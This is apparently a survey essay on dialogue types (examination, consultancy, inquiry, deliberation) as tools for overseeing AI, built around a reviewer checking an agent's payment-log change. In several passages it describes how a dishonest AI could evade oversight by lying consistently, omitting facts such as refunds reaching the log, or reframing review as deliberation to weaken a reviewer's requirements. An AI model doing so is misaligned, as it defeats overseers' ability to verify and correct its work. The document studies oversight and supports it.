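Walton also considers who has to produce evidence once somebody asks a critical question. His answer, which he and Thomas Gordon built into a computer system called Carneades, depends on the question. If someone asks for backup evidence, the other side must provide it or the argument fails. But someone who questions an expert's trustworthiness has to support the doubt, for instance by showing that the expert has lied before. Until they do, the other side can simply reply that the expert is reliable.

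Presuming that an expert is reliable is a reasonable default for humans, who have reputations to lose, but a poor one for overseeing an AI whose honesty is in question. A judge would do better to treat the AI as unreliable until there is evidence otherwise. The AI's own claims to be honest can't provide that evidence, because a dishonest AI would make them too. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier cases in which someone later found out the truth.

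Some philosophers would give up on expert opinion altogether. Mizrahi (2013) argued that it is weak evidence because experts do little better than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi considered only the bare step from "an expert says so" to "it is so" and ignored what the answers to the critical questions would add. Walton still thinks it is generally a mistake to trust experts. He recommends accepting what they say provisionally and continuing to question them, although he admits that an expert's authority can make a layperson's doubts look presumptuous.

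### Examination dialogue

Lawyers, oral examiners and political interviewers question people without taking their word for things. In *Discovering Inconsistency through Examination Dialogues* (2005), Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon proposed adding this practice, which they called examination dialogue, to Walton and Krabbe's typology of dialogues. Walton's *Examination dialogue* (2006) developed it into a framework for questioning expert opinion. The questioner draws out the responder's position to see how well the responder understands the subject or to expose an inconsistency. This differs from information-seeking because the questioner may already have an opinion, and from persuasion because the questioner may not want to change the responder's mind.

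*Asking the Right Question* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2008) emphasizes questioning a responder to learn why they believe something. A good question therefore leaves no room for evasion, and any answer to it reveals the responder's principles.

Both works use a value-based argumentation framework, which consists of a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, a set of values, and a function that assigns each argument the value it promotes. People rank the values differently. An attack succeeds unless the responder ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The responder can accept an argument if every attack on it either fails or comes from an argument defeated by an accepted argument.

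For the payment change, suppose there are two values, speed and privacy, and three arguments:

- **Share** (speed): give the support firm the log, because its staff can then help customers faster.
- **Trace** (privacy): the firm could trace customers through the order numbers, so it should not have the log. This attacks Share.
- **Mask** (privacy): random codes in place of the order numbers would prevent tracing. This attacks Trace.

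Share also attacks Mask, because the codes would slow the staff down. The attacks therefore form a loop, and the outcome depends on the ranking:

| Ranking | Share | Trace | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy above speed | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Speed above privacy | Accepted | Accepted, but outweighed | Rejected |

If privacy ranks highest, Share's attack on Mask fails. Mask then defeats Trace, so nothing defeats Share. If speed ranks highest, Share defeats Mask, so Trace survives, but it cannot defeat Share, which promotes a higher value.

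An agent with either ranking would agree that the support firm should have the log, so the reviewer can't learn the agent's priorities by asking whether it should. The reviewer learns more by asking, "Why is that acceptable, if the firm could trace customers?" An agent that answers "Because random codes will prevent it" has committed itself to putting privacy first, while one that answers "Because faster help matters more" has committed itself to putting speed first. Bench-Capon and colleagues illustrate a forced commitment with a loop that has the same structure.

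Suppose the reviewer instead asks two narrower questions. The first is whether the support firm could trace a customer through the log, and the agent says no. The second, several minutes later, is whether random codes should replace the order numbers, and the agent says, "No, they would slow the staff down." Each answer sounds sensible alone, but together they reject both Trace and Mask. This is inconsistent with both rankings, because only the codes would have prevented the tracing.

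In Dunne and colleagues' version, the questioner may ask about each argument once, and the responder can accept it, deny it or decline to comment. The questioner wins by showing that the replies cannot all be right or by working out a view that the responder withheld, and must otherwise concede. For example, if the agent rejects Trace and will not comment on Mask, the reviewer can read the agent's view of Mask from the table.

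Choosing the question is easy with three arguments but hard in general. Ten values have more than 3.6 million possible rankings. Bench-Capon and colleagues recommend challenging arguments that a responder must accept under every ranking but cannot defend without relying on a particular one. In their example, only one of seven arguments qualifies. They prove that deciding whether an argument has a defense independent of any ranking is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A dishonest responder also faces a hard problem, because Dunne and colleagues report that deciding whether a "no comment" will lose the game is coNP-complete. But both results concern the worst case, and a model more capable than its judge may often find a safe reply.

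A more basic problem for the reviewer is that the framework assumes both parties know which arguments exist and which attack which. A reviewer who doesn't know that order numbers can lead to names wouldn't think to ask about Trace.

### A consistent falsehood

Even a questioner who knows every argument cannot catch a responder who lies consistently. Dunne and colleagues point this out for their three-argument loop, where the responder can accept one argument and deny another while believing the reverse. In the payment example, the agent might say that random codes have replaced the order numbers and that the firm therefore cannot trace anyone. These answers are consistent with each other whether or not the order numbers have been replaced.

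A questioner can ask for details that outside evidence might contradict. *PICon* (2026) describes an automated interrogator that questions AI systems playing invented people. It is instructed to treat the persona's memories as fabricated and to look for contradictions, vague answers and claims about things that do not exist. If the persona claims to have a job, the interrogator must eventually ask for the company, job title, manager's name, office location and route to work. Finding that the company does not exist would show that the story is false, even if it is consistent.

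The reviewer could ask which line of which file replaces the order numbers, then open the file. Zhang and colleagues treat purely clarifying questions as a guide to later checks, and count only the checks as evidence.

### Consultancy

Experiments on consultancy measure how well judges do when they can do little besides ask questions. Michael and colleagues gave judges difficult questions about science fiction stories the judges could not read. A consultant who had read the story defended one of two answers and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could keep asking questions, but doing so slightly lowered their score. With human consultants, judges chose the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 84% in debates between humans. Consultants who defended the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time.

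In 52% of the judges' errors in these consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. That is only about 13 cases, but they fit the rest of the data. Consultants quoted more text per round than debaters did, but a consultant could still leave out the passage that mattered, which an opponent in a debate would have quoted. Careful questioning did draw out the evidence in some consultancies, although Michael and colleagues expected this to become harder with larger bodies of evidence and more skillful experts.

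GPT-4 was a poor liar in 2023. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because catching it in a clumsy lie revealed which side it was on. AI no longer has this weakness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI to be more persuasive than human experts.

### Letting the consultant choose its side

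The comparison between debate and consultancy is flawed because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used the same rule and acknowledge that it probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue more bluntly that showing debate beats this kind of consultancy amounts to showing that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

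Michael and colleagues chose the rule to simulate a worst case, in which training has taught a model to sound truthful, and because the even odds made consultancy comparable to debate. They also noted that a real model might be right more than half the time. Everyday users can do quite well by believing a model that is usually right.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the AI consultant choose which answer to defend. In training, the model argues for its chosen answer and receives more reward the more it convinces the judge. If its best argument for the correct answer is more convincing than its best argument for the incorrect one, even a model with hidden aims gets the most reward by defending the truth, so after training people can accept whichever answer it picks. If the two arguments are equally convincing, a dishonest model can pick the wrong answer every time, while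 a consultant with a randomly assigned side would still be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the arguments were equally convincing should not consult an AI about that question.

A commenter on the proposal saw no reason to expect c to exceed i when the judge is not an expert and the consultant has no opponent. A model could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of these arguments might accept it.

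Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without training the consultant to be convincing. Their consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5, picked the right answer for 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, 84% of text-only questions where both had the same information, and 71% of questions with images. The AI judges could question the consultant, but they were equally convinced whether it was right or wrong, so they adopted its mistakes. With an opponent present, they caught many more of the wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer of the right ones. Because the consultant lacked this training, the results do not settle whether Roger's incentive would work.

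Accuracy can also be a misleading measure. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues observe that a judge who believes everything a mostly truthful model says will score well while providing no oversight whatsoever. They suggest measuring how much a model gains by being truthful:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. If they are equal, the model gains nothing by being honest.

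Consultancy was tested on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge did worse with consultancy than when it read a single argument it could not question, and worse than when it relied on its own opinion. Questioning the consultant apparently made the judge easier to manipulate. One small judge model is weak evidence, but the result contradicts the natural assumption that being able to ask questions can only help.

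### People who cross-examine a model

Human judges might be better interrogators. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people question GPT-3.5 however they liked. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers selected questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. The researchers also suggested techniques, such as asking for specific facts first, or presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation.

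Participants were right 55% of the time before they questioned the model and 71% afterwards. If they had simply believed its direct answers, they would have scored 75%.

The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants still reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of these, the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. Examination dialogue worked as intended in another 40, where participants drew out contradictions, combined what they had learned from several lines of questioning, or did both. But the totals imply that participants also rejected a correct answer from the model about 100 times. A contradiction may have misled some of them, since a model can contradict itself while defending a correct answer.

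Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before they began. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, although not significantly better overall.

Earlier results had looked more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people talking to a model outperformed both the model alone and people without it, and suspected that cross-examination had contributed. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right, though people may have talked longer about harder questions. Still, a simpler strategy could explain part of the original success. People could have answered the questions they knew and believed the model on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn things that only people used to know.

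Questioning can also make people more confident in a mistake. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultant and by 9.9% with a debate.

Outside checks don't always solve the problem. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the incorrect ones. Someone searching the web has to decide what to look for and which pages to believe, and can easily find support for an answer they already expect to be true. The reviewer of the payment change has an easier task because they only need to check whether the settings file contains the line the agent described.

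## Inquiry: AI systems working together towards a proof

In an inquiry, the participants work together, without defending a side, to settle whether one statement is true. They pool what they know and look for what is missing. Walton describes inquiry as cooperative and directed at the truth, and it can end in three ways: the participants prove the statement, disprove it, or show that the available evidence is not enough to do either. The last result requires an exhaustive search. For the payment change, saying "we found no leak" would not be enough. The participants would have to show that they had examined everything they could access, and name what they could not, such as the support firm's own software.

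Walton compares inquiry to what Aristotle called demonstration, in which the premises have to be better known than the conclusion. This rules out circular arguments. An agent could not prove that the log is safe by citing its own description of the change, since anyone who doubts that the log is safe will also doubt the description. Medical research comes close to this ideal when researchers rely on randomized trials and decide in advance which evidence they will accept. A reviewer could similarly announce, before two AI systems start work, that a claim about the log counts as proved only if they supply a test that anyone can rerun.

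### A record that only grows

Strict inquiry is cumulative and allows no retractions, so it suits an audit record, which lets somebody check later how a team reached a decision. Suppose two AI systems examine the payment change and write down each statement they accept and the evidence for it. An auditor who opens the record a month later can rely on any entry without searching the rest for a retraction.

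A cumulative record also preserves mistakes. The two systems might read an outdated list of permissions and accept that the support firm cannot look up order numbers. If they later found the line in the settings file that grants access, the strict rule would prevent them from retracting the false statement. Walton therefore treats strict inquiry as one end of a spectrum. Where opinions conflict and the evidence is uncertain, he gives up cumulativeness but keeps cooperation. His example is medical care, in which several specialists share knowledge that is incomplete and partly inconsistent. Black and Hunter built a formal inquiry system for such cases, but it still holds each agent's beliefs fixed during a dialogue, a restriction they hoped to remove.

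An audit record doesn't need the strict rule against retraction, as long as nobody deletes anything. Whoever retracts a statement adds a new entry giving the reason, so the record still only grows. The set of accepted statements can shrink, because every conclusion that relied on the retracted statement loses its support until somebody finds another argument for it.

### Investigating without disagreeing

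Some theorists doubt that inquiry is a separate activity. Pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of argumentation, centers on the "critical discussion", an ideal model in which two parties resolve a difference of opinion by arguing reasonably. They apply the model to argumentative texts in general, so on this view an inquiry would be another attempt to resolve a disagreement.

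Blair (2006) argues in *Investigations and the Critical Discussion Model* that this stretches the theory too far. He describes an "epistemic investigation", avoiding the word "inquiry" because Walton uses it for a narrower search for proof. An investigation starts with a question that has at least two plausible answers. The investigators collect arguments for and against each answer, look for weak arguments, and repair or abandon them. They can also revise the answers. Finally, they judge which answer has the best support.

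An investigator need not have an opinion, and someone without an opinion has nothing to disagree about. A defender of pragma-dialectics could reply that an undecided person is "of two minds" and so resembles two people who disagree. Blair answers that an undecided person holds neither opinion, not both. People can disagree with what they used to think, but not with themselves at a single moment.

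He does concede that the model fits the inner workings of an investigation. Any proposed answer can be treated as a claim that one party defends and another attacks, so an investigation can look like a series of critical discussions. He proposes keeping the general pattern of argument and counterargument but dropping the assumption that its purpose is to resolve a disagreement. A later reply to Blair, *Should "Argument" Be Defined Without Reference To Use?* (2010), disputes his definition of an argument but accepts that a dialogue can aim at inquiry.

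A transcript full of objections and replies could come from a debate or an inquiry. Debaters protect their own arguments, while investigators look for weaknesses in theirs. Under Blair's rule for the burden of proof, an argument stands until somebody finds a weakness in it, because otherwise every argument would need another to support it, without end. The rule is safe only if all the investigators look for weaknesses, because if two AI systems neglect this duty, a bad argument stands by default.

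### Building one argument together

Most formal research on dialogue concerns persuasion. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, propose focusing on inquiry instead when people and AI reason together. They are mainly interested in decisions that involve human values, where they want an AI to help a person explore the possible positions without pushing one. In their example, an assistant suggests a beach vacation in Dubai or Miami. The user picks Miami and, when the assistant asks why, mentions an Amnesty International report about labor practices in Dubai. The assistant learns something about her values that it can use again.

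In the usual models of persuasion, each participant builds its own arguments and attacks the other's. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want participants to be able to build an argument together. Suppose the agent that wrote the payment change knows that the log records order numbers, and another AI knows that the support firm's staff can turn an order number into a name. These facts show a leak only when combined. If the first agent were debating in defense of its change, it would have no reason to mention the order numbers. Participants in an inquiry may also attack their own arguments, which persuasion models forbid.

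The dialogue should also draw out missing premises, such as the agent's assumption that an order number doesn't identify anyone. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues would not let an incomplete argument defeat another.

Ideally, such a dialogue establishes a claim exactly when the claim follows from the information the participants have put forward or hold between them. This assumes that participants are honest and exhaustive, meaning that they make every contribution the rules allow. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable because the participants share a goal. They are much less reasonable when the purpose of the dialogue is to check whether an AI can be trusted. The agent could defeat the inquiry without saying anything false, by never mentioning that refunds reach the log by another route. An honest model might leave out the same fact because it never thought of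 refunds. The reviewer could not tell from the transcript which of these had happened, or that anything was missing.

### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested a cooperative protocol on AI models in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They call it Disagreement Resolution and base it on mediation, in which a third party helps people reach an agreement instead of ruling on their dispute. It uses two AI consultants, which can change their answers, unlike the consultant in ordinary consultancy:

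1. Both consultants answer the same multiple-choice question independently and explain their reasoning.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every conflict between them, and states who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns.
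5. The judge receives their final positions and chooses an answer. The judge may reject an answer that both consultants accept.

The exchange is supposed to isolate the crux, which is the premise, step of reasoning or smaller question that causes the disagreement. The idea comes from Double Crux, a technique for disagreements between people. If two AIs disagree about whether the payment change exposes customer data, they may find that they agree about what the log records and disagree only about whether the support firm can look up an order number. The reviewer can check that point far more easily than the whole change.

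When exactly one consultant is right, a turn can go in four ways:

| The consultant that is right | The consultant that is wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer ("persistence") | Adopts the right answer ("recovery") | Truth consensus |
| Adopts the wrong answer ("overthinking") | Keeps its answer ("stubbornness") | Agreement trap |
| Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | They still disagree |
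| Adopts the wrong answer | Adopts the right answer | They swap answers and still disagree |

If they still disagree after the last turn, which Jiang and colleagues call disagreement collapse, the judge has to choose between them.

The two consultants swapped answers in the paper's worked example. The puzzle was to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to pick the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, which is right because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, and its calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, left out a 7. On the first turn each adopted the other's answer, and on the second both switched back. On the third, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again and Claude stayed there, pointing out for the first time that the calculation for 6 used only three numbers. That was the crux, and anyone could have settled it by counting. GPT-4o reported high confidence on all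 three turns.

### What the average hides

The experiment covered 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges. In the comparison with two independent consultants, each argued for its answer over five rounds without reading the other's argument. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over judges and question sets, and adds two simple strategies for comparison:

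| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Pick one of the two answers at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always follow the stronger consultant | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set. But debate was a weak baseline, since a judge could have done as well by choosing between the two answers at random. Following the stronger consultant would have worked slightly better than Disagreement Resolution. Reading two independent arguments also worked slightly better with GPT-4o and Claude.

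This comparison is a little unfair, because a judge may not know which consultant is stronger. Jiang and colleagues also ran the experiment on a balanced selection of questions, where each consultant was right about half the time and always following one of them would score about 50%. Disagreement Resolution averaged 59%, so its discussion contributed more than deference to the better model. Debate averaged 42%.

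The judge contributed very little. The consultants nearly always ended in agreement, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. A formula in the paper shows why the judge then hardly matters. Leaving out small error terms, it is:

judge's accuracy ≈ P(truth consensus) + q × P(disagreement collapse)

Here q is the probability that the judge picks the right answer when the consultants still disagree. They ended in disagreement in at most 4% of cases, so even q = 1 would barely raise overall accuracy. In an agreement trap, the judge can be right only by overruling both consultants. With GPT-4o and Claude, the results imply at least 145 agreement traps in 367 questions, and GPT-4o-mini can have caught at most two of them.

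Stronger judges gained less from Disagreement Resolution. For GPT-4o and Claude, the researchers ranked three judges by how well they did alone. The weakest did 6.3 percentage points better with Disagreement Resolution than with debate, while the other two did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can extract useful information from the conflict between the consultants. The judge loses that information when the consultants settle the conflict themselves.

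### Why consultants agree on wrong answers

An agreement trap happens when the consultant with the right answer gives it up. The paper reports how often each model made each move, and from these figures one can calculate how readily the models changed their answers:

| Consultant | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
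| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones, so its agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Kimi was the best at keeping right answers while abandoning wrong ones, which helps explain why its pair did better. All four models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be harder to talk out of a right answer. Telling GPT-4o or Claude to resist or seek agreement made almost no difference on the one question set where the researchers tried it.

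The consultants' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Jiang and colleagues measured calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual correctness, by counting high, medium and low confidence as probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They then averaged the squared difference between this probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. They report good calibration for moves that ended on the right answer, with scores of about 0.1, and poor calibration for the rest, at about 0.5. However, a model that always claimed high confidence would show a similar split, scoring 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 came close to this, with about 0.07 and 0.54. Averaged over all their moves, the four models scored between 0.24 and 0.27, about the same as the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting medium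 confidence.

This also limits the paper's main theorem, which states that Disagreement Resolution does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants are reasonably calibrated. The proof guarantees a truth consensus with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the worse of the two consultants' final calibration scores. When β is 0.25, this bound is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee for consultants like these.

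Disagreement Resolution also lacks two features of an inquiry. It stops when the consultants agree, even if they have proved nothing. And the judge must select one of the listed answers, so nobody can conclude that the evidence is insufficient. In Walton and Krabbe's terms, it starts from a conflict of opinions, as persuasion does, and shares only its goal with inquiry.

Jiang and colleagues do not test dishonest models. They assume that consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and state that a dishonest model would make debate and Disagreement Resolution "similarly vulnerable". That seems doubtful, because a debater loses if the judge believes its opponent's lie, whereas a consultant may adopt its partner's lie, and the judge then hears it from both of them. If both models are dishonest, debaters at least still have a reason to expose each other.

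### Collaboration without consensus

Models can work together without having to agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares competitive debate, which it likens to persuasion, with two cooperative formats. In the consensus-seeking format, models revise their answers towards agreement. In the collaborative format, which the paper likens to inquiry, each model keeps defending one answer but is told to help the judge find the truth. Each model proposes tests that could settle the question, applies them to both answers, accepts the other side's valid points and names one way its own argument could fail. A program checks the models' quotations. If the models agree at the start, they skip the discussion.

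This is closer to what Blair describes, because the models criticize their own arguments, and the judge can still see where they disagree. Chen and colleagues tested it on finding errors in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task, such as writing a mathematics problem that meets given requirements. They used the F2 score, which combines the share of errors a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to catching errors. These are averages over ten runs, with the first model in each pair also acting as judge:

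| Models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaboration did better than both other formats in every row, though only slightly better than consensus-seeking. Chen and colleagues found that how the consensus-seeking models settled their disagreements had little to do with which model was right. A strong model paired with a weaker one would abandon its correct judgment to reach agreement, much as GPT-4o did in Disagreement Resolution.

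The scores can mislead because about 62% of the GPT-4 responses contained an error. A checker that flagged every response as faulty would score about 89, higher than anything in the table. So a format can gain points by making models flag more responses, without making them better at telling good responses from bad. The transcripts are better evidence. Where the models disagreed, an independent rater found the largest share of supported claims in collaborative transcripts and the largest share of contradicted claims in competitive ones.

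Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that collaboration is at least as good as competition. The proof compares the worst stable outcome of competitive debate, in which the messages tell the judge nothing, with the best stable outcome of collaboration. It also defines collaborators as models that want to inform the judge. It therefore shows that competition alone guarantees nothing, but not that real models will collaborate when asked.

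### Shared information and the missing critic

Cooperation helps when the participants have different things to contribute. Chen and colleagues estimate that pairing different models would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors if a judge could always pick the model that was right. Two copies of the same model have much less to contribute to each other. When both participants were GPT-4o-mini, the collaborative format scored 80.9, while the model alone scored 82.2.

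*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reached a similar result with copies of three different models. On a set of hard general-knowledge questions, copies that discussed their answers did better than a model answering once, but a model that reconsidered its own answer alone did at least as well as the copies that discussed theirs. Some of the apparent benefit of discussion therefore comes from making a second attempt. For the payment change, adding another copy of the agent to the inquiry would probably help little, while a different model, or one with access to the support firm's systems, could supply the missing half of the argument.

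Unlike a debate, an inquiry has no opponent who gains by finding a mistake, so the participants look for weaknesses only because they are instructed to. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues trained their models to cooperate, so their experiments show how models behave when they have nothing to gain by ignoring that instruction. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, a reward for winning outweighed an instruction to confirm correct solutions. A reward for reaching agreement could just as easily outweigh an instruction to seek the truth. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding models for how much each message reveals about the right answer, but calculating that reward requires questions with known answers.

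Both studies also used only AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their mistakes more than it helped weaker AI models, so the poor results for debate may not apply to human reviewers. It is also unknown whether people would accept a consensus as readily as GPT-4o-mini did.

A reviewer can have each AI record its answer and reasons before it reads the other's, which preserves some of the information lost when the AIs come to agree. If one of them later changes its answer about the log, the reviewer can ask which fact led it to do so and look that fact up. If they agreed from the start, the reviewer still has to find out whether they checked the same thing independently or made the same assumption about order numbers.

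## Deliberation: deciding what to do with an AI's answer

At the end of the afternoon, the reviewer has to decide whether to release the payment change. Knowing whether the log exposes customer data would help but would not settle the decision, because the reviewer could hold back a safe change if a big sale starts tomorrow, or release a flawed one with the log switched off. Whether a claim is true is a different question from whether to act on it. In *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton (2013) use an idea from the philosopher John Searle to explain that people in an inquiry try to fit their beliefs to the world, while people in a deliberation try to fit the world to what they want.

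People's goals and preferences are therefore proper reasons in a deliberation. *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001) points out that appealing to them would be out of place in a search for the truth. The support firm's need for the log by Monday is a reason to release the change, but not a reason to believe that the log is safe.

A deliberation starts from a practical question, such as "What should we do about the payment change?" Nobody has a thesis to prove at the start, and proposals appear only later. The topic may change as the participants deal with one problem and run into another, whereas Walton describes the topic of a persuasion dialogue as fixed throughout. Hitchcock and colleagues add that the participants may have to pool what they know before anyone has a convincing argument for the best option.

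### Arguing about an action is not yet deliberating

Walton warns that people can argue about an action without deliberating. One of his examples is a debate on a debating website about whether colleges should ban fraternities. The debaters cannot ban fraternities themselves, so he classifies their exchange as persuasion about an action. Two AIs debating whether to release the payment change are in the same position, since only the reviewer can release it.

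Atkinson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented conversations about where to eat. Harry wants Thai food, Jane wants good, healthy food, and George wants good food as cheaply as possible. In the first conversation, Harry proposes a Thai restaurant and tries to persuade the others, telling Jane that Thai food is healthy and George that the meal, even with a taxi, costs no more than the Italian alternative. They agree to go. In the second conversation, the three friends work out the choice together, with nobody arguing for a particular restaurant. They establish that they want good food, atmosphere and wine, find that two restaurants qualify, and choose the closer one, which is Italian.

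The friends have the same preferences in both conversations, but different criteria decide the outcome. When Harry tries to persuade Jane and George, he has to satisfy their own criteria, and they can refuse until he does. When the friends deliberate, they build a shared rule, and nobody may insist on a private preference. They broke the tie by distance, which was not among anyone's original criteria.

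This makes deliberation risky for oversight. If the reviewer and the agent deliberate as equals, the agent helps choose the criteria for approving its own change. Atkinson and colleagues describe how a persuader whose proposal fails the other party's criteria could exploit this by turning the conversation into a deliberation, where the persuader no longer has the burden of proof and gains an equal say. For example, suppose the reviewer requires that no outside firm be able to identify customers, and the agent replies, "Let's work out together how much privacy makes sense here." A reviewer who agrees gives up a requirement they were entitled to enforce.

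The reviewer may not notice, because both types of dialogue use the same moves. For *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues*, Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) wrote software that generates both restaurant conversations. While writing it, they found that the 2013 rules let participants make claims only about options they found acceptable, so nobody could object to a bad one. They added a "counterclaim" move, which a reviewer would almost certainly need.

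### The eight stages of a deliberation

McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons (2007), in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, developed a formal model with eight stages, which they had first presented in 2001. The payment change could go through them like this:

| Stage | What the participants do | For the payment change |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Raise a governing question | "What should we do about the payment change?" |
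| Inform | Discuss goals, constraints, facts and the perspectives from which to judge proposals | Support staff need to see failed payments. No outside firm may identify customers. The agent says the log records only order numbers. |
| Propose | Suggest actions | The agent suggests releasing the change today, and the reviewer suggests waiting a week. |
| Consider | Comment on the proposals from each perspective | Releasing today is better for customer service, and waiting is better for privacy. |
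| Revise | Change the proposals, goals or question, and check facts | The reviewer finds that support staff can turn an order number into a name. The agent suggests random codes instead. |
| Recommend | Put one option to the group | The reviewer recommends releasing the change with random codes, once a test shows that they work. |
| Confirm | Commit to the option | Both confirm it. |
| Close | Leave the dialogue | The reviewer records the decision. |

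Participants can repeat every stage except the first, and the order is only partly fixed. They must exchange information before they propose anything, make a proposal before they consider, revise or recommend one, and recommend an option before they confirm it. Once everyone has confirmed, the dialogue must close, and reopening the question requires a new dialogue.

A deliberation can also end without a decision. *Towards a richer model of deliberation dialogue*, which proposes criteria for when to stop, argues that it may still be successful. But until the reviewer decides, the change waits. Walton, Atkinson and colleagues (2010), in *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue*, note that even doing nothing can count as a course of action, because it has consequences. The reviewer should therefore list waiting among the proposals and compare its drawbacks with those of the others.

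The 2001 version requires everyone to agree, so the agent could veto the rejection of its own work. Hitchcock and colleagues chose unanimity for simplicity and say that a group could vote instead. They also wanted a model in which the participants could be equals, which they contrast with TRAINS, a computer assistant that helped a rail-freight scheduler and treated the human's goal as paramount. That inequality is an advantage when overseeing an AI. The agent can contribute proposals and facts, but the reviewer should set the goals and have the final say.

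The eight stages don't require the participants to check a fact before they decide. An asserted fact stands until somebody asks for a justification. As with a proposal, whoever asserted it must then defend it in an embedded persuasion dialogue or retract it. Suppose the agent asserts that the support firm cannot identify customers, and the reviewer asks why. The discussion of release dates pauses while the agent tries to convince the reviewer, perhaps by citing the firm's permissions. If the agent fails and retracts the statement, the deliberation resumes without it, and "release it today" loses its main support.

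The model also lets participants "propose" a fact, which is a weaker move than asserting it. Participants can be asked to justify only the statements they are committed to, and proposing a fact does not commit them to it. Before relying on the agent's suggestion that order numbers are probably harmless, the reviewer should therefore ask whether the agent asserts it.

### Settling the facts first

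A persuasion dialogue inside a deliberation succeeds if the reviewer accepts the statement, whether or not it is true. Atkinson and colleagues think questions of fact within a deliberation call for an inquiry, because everyone should want the group's knowledge to be as complete as possible.

*An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion* (Riley, Atkinson and colleagues, 2011) describes a system in which each software agent first opens an inquiry into the statements it uses to describe the current situation. The agents contribute every relevant fact and rule they have. They then argue for and against actions, and the system recommends one according to a ranking of values.

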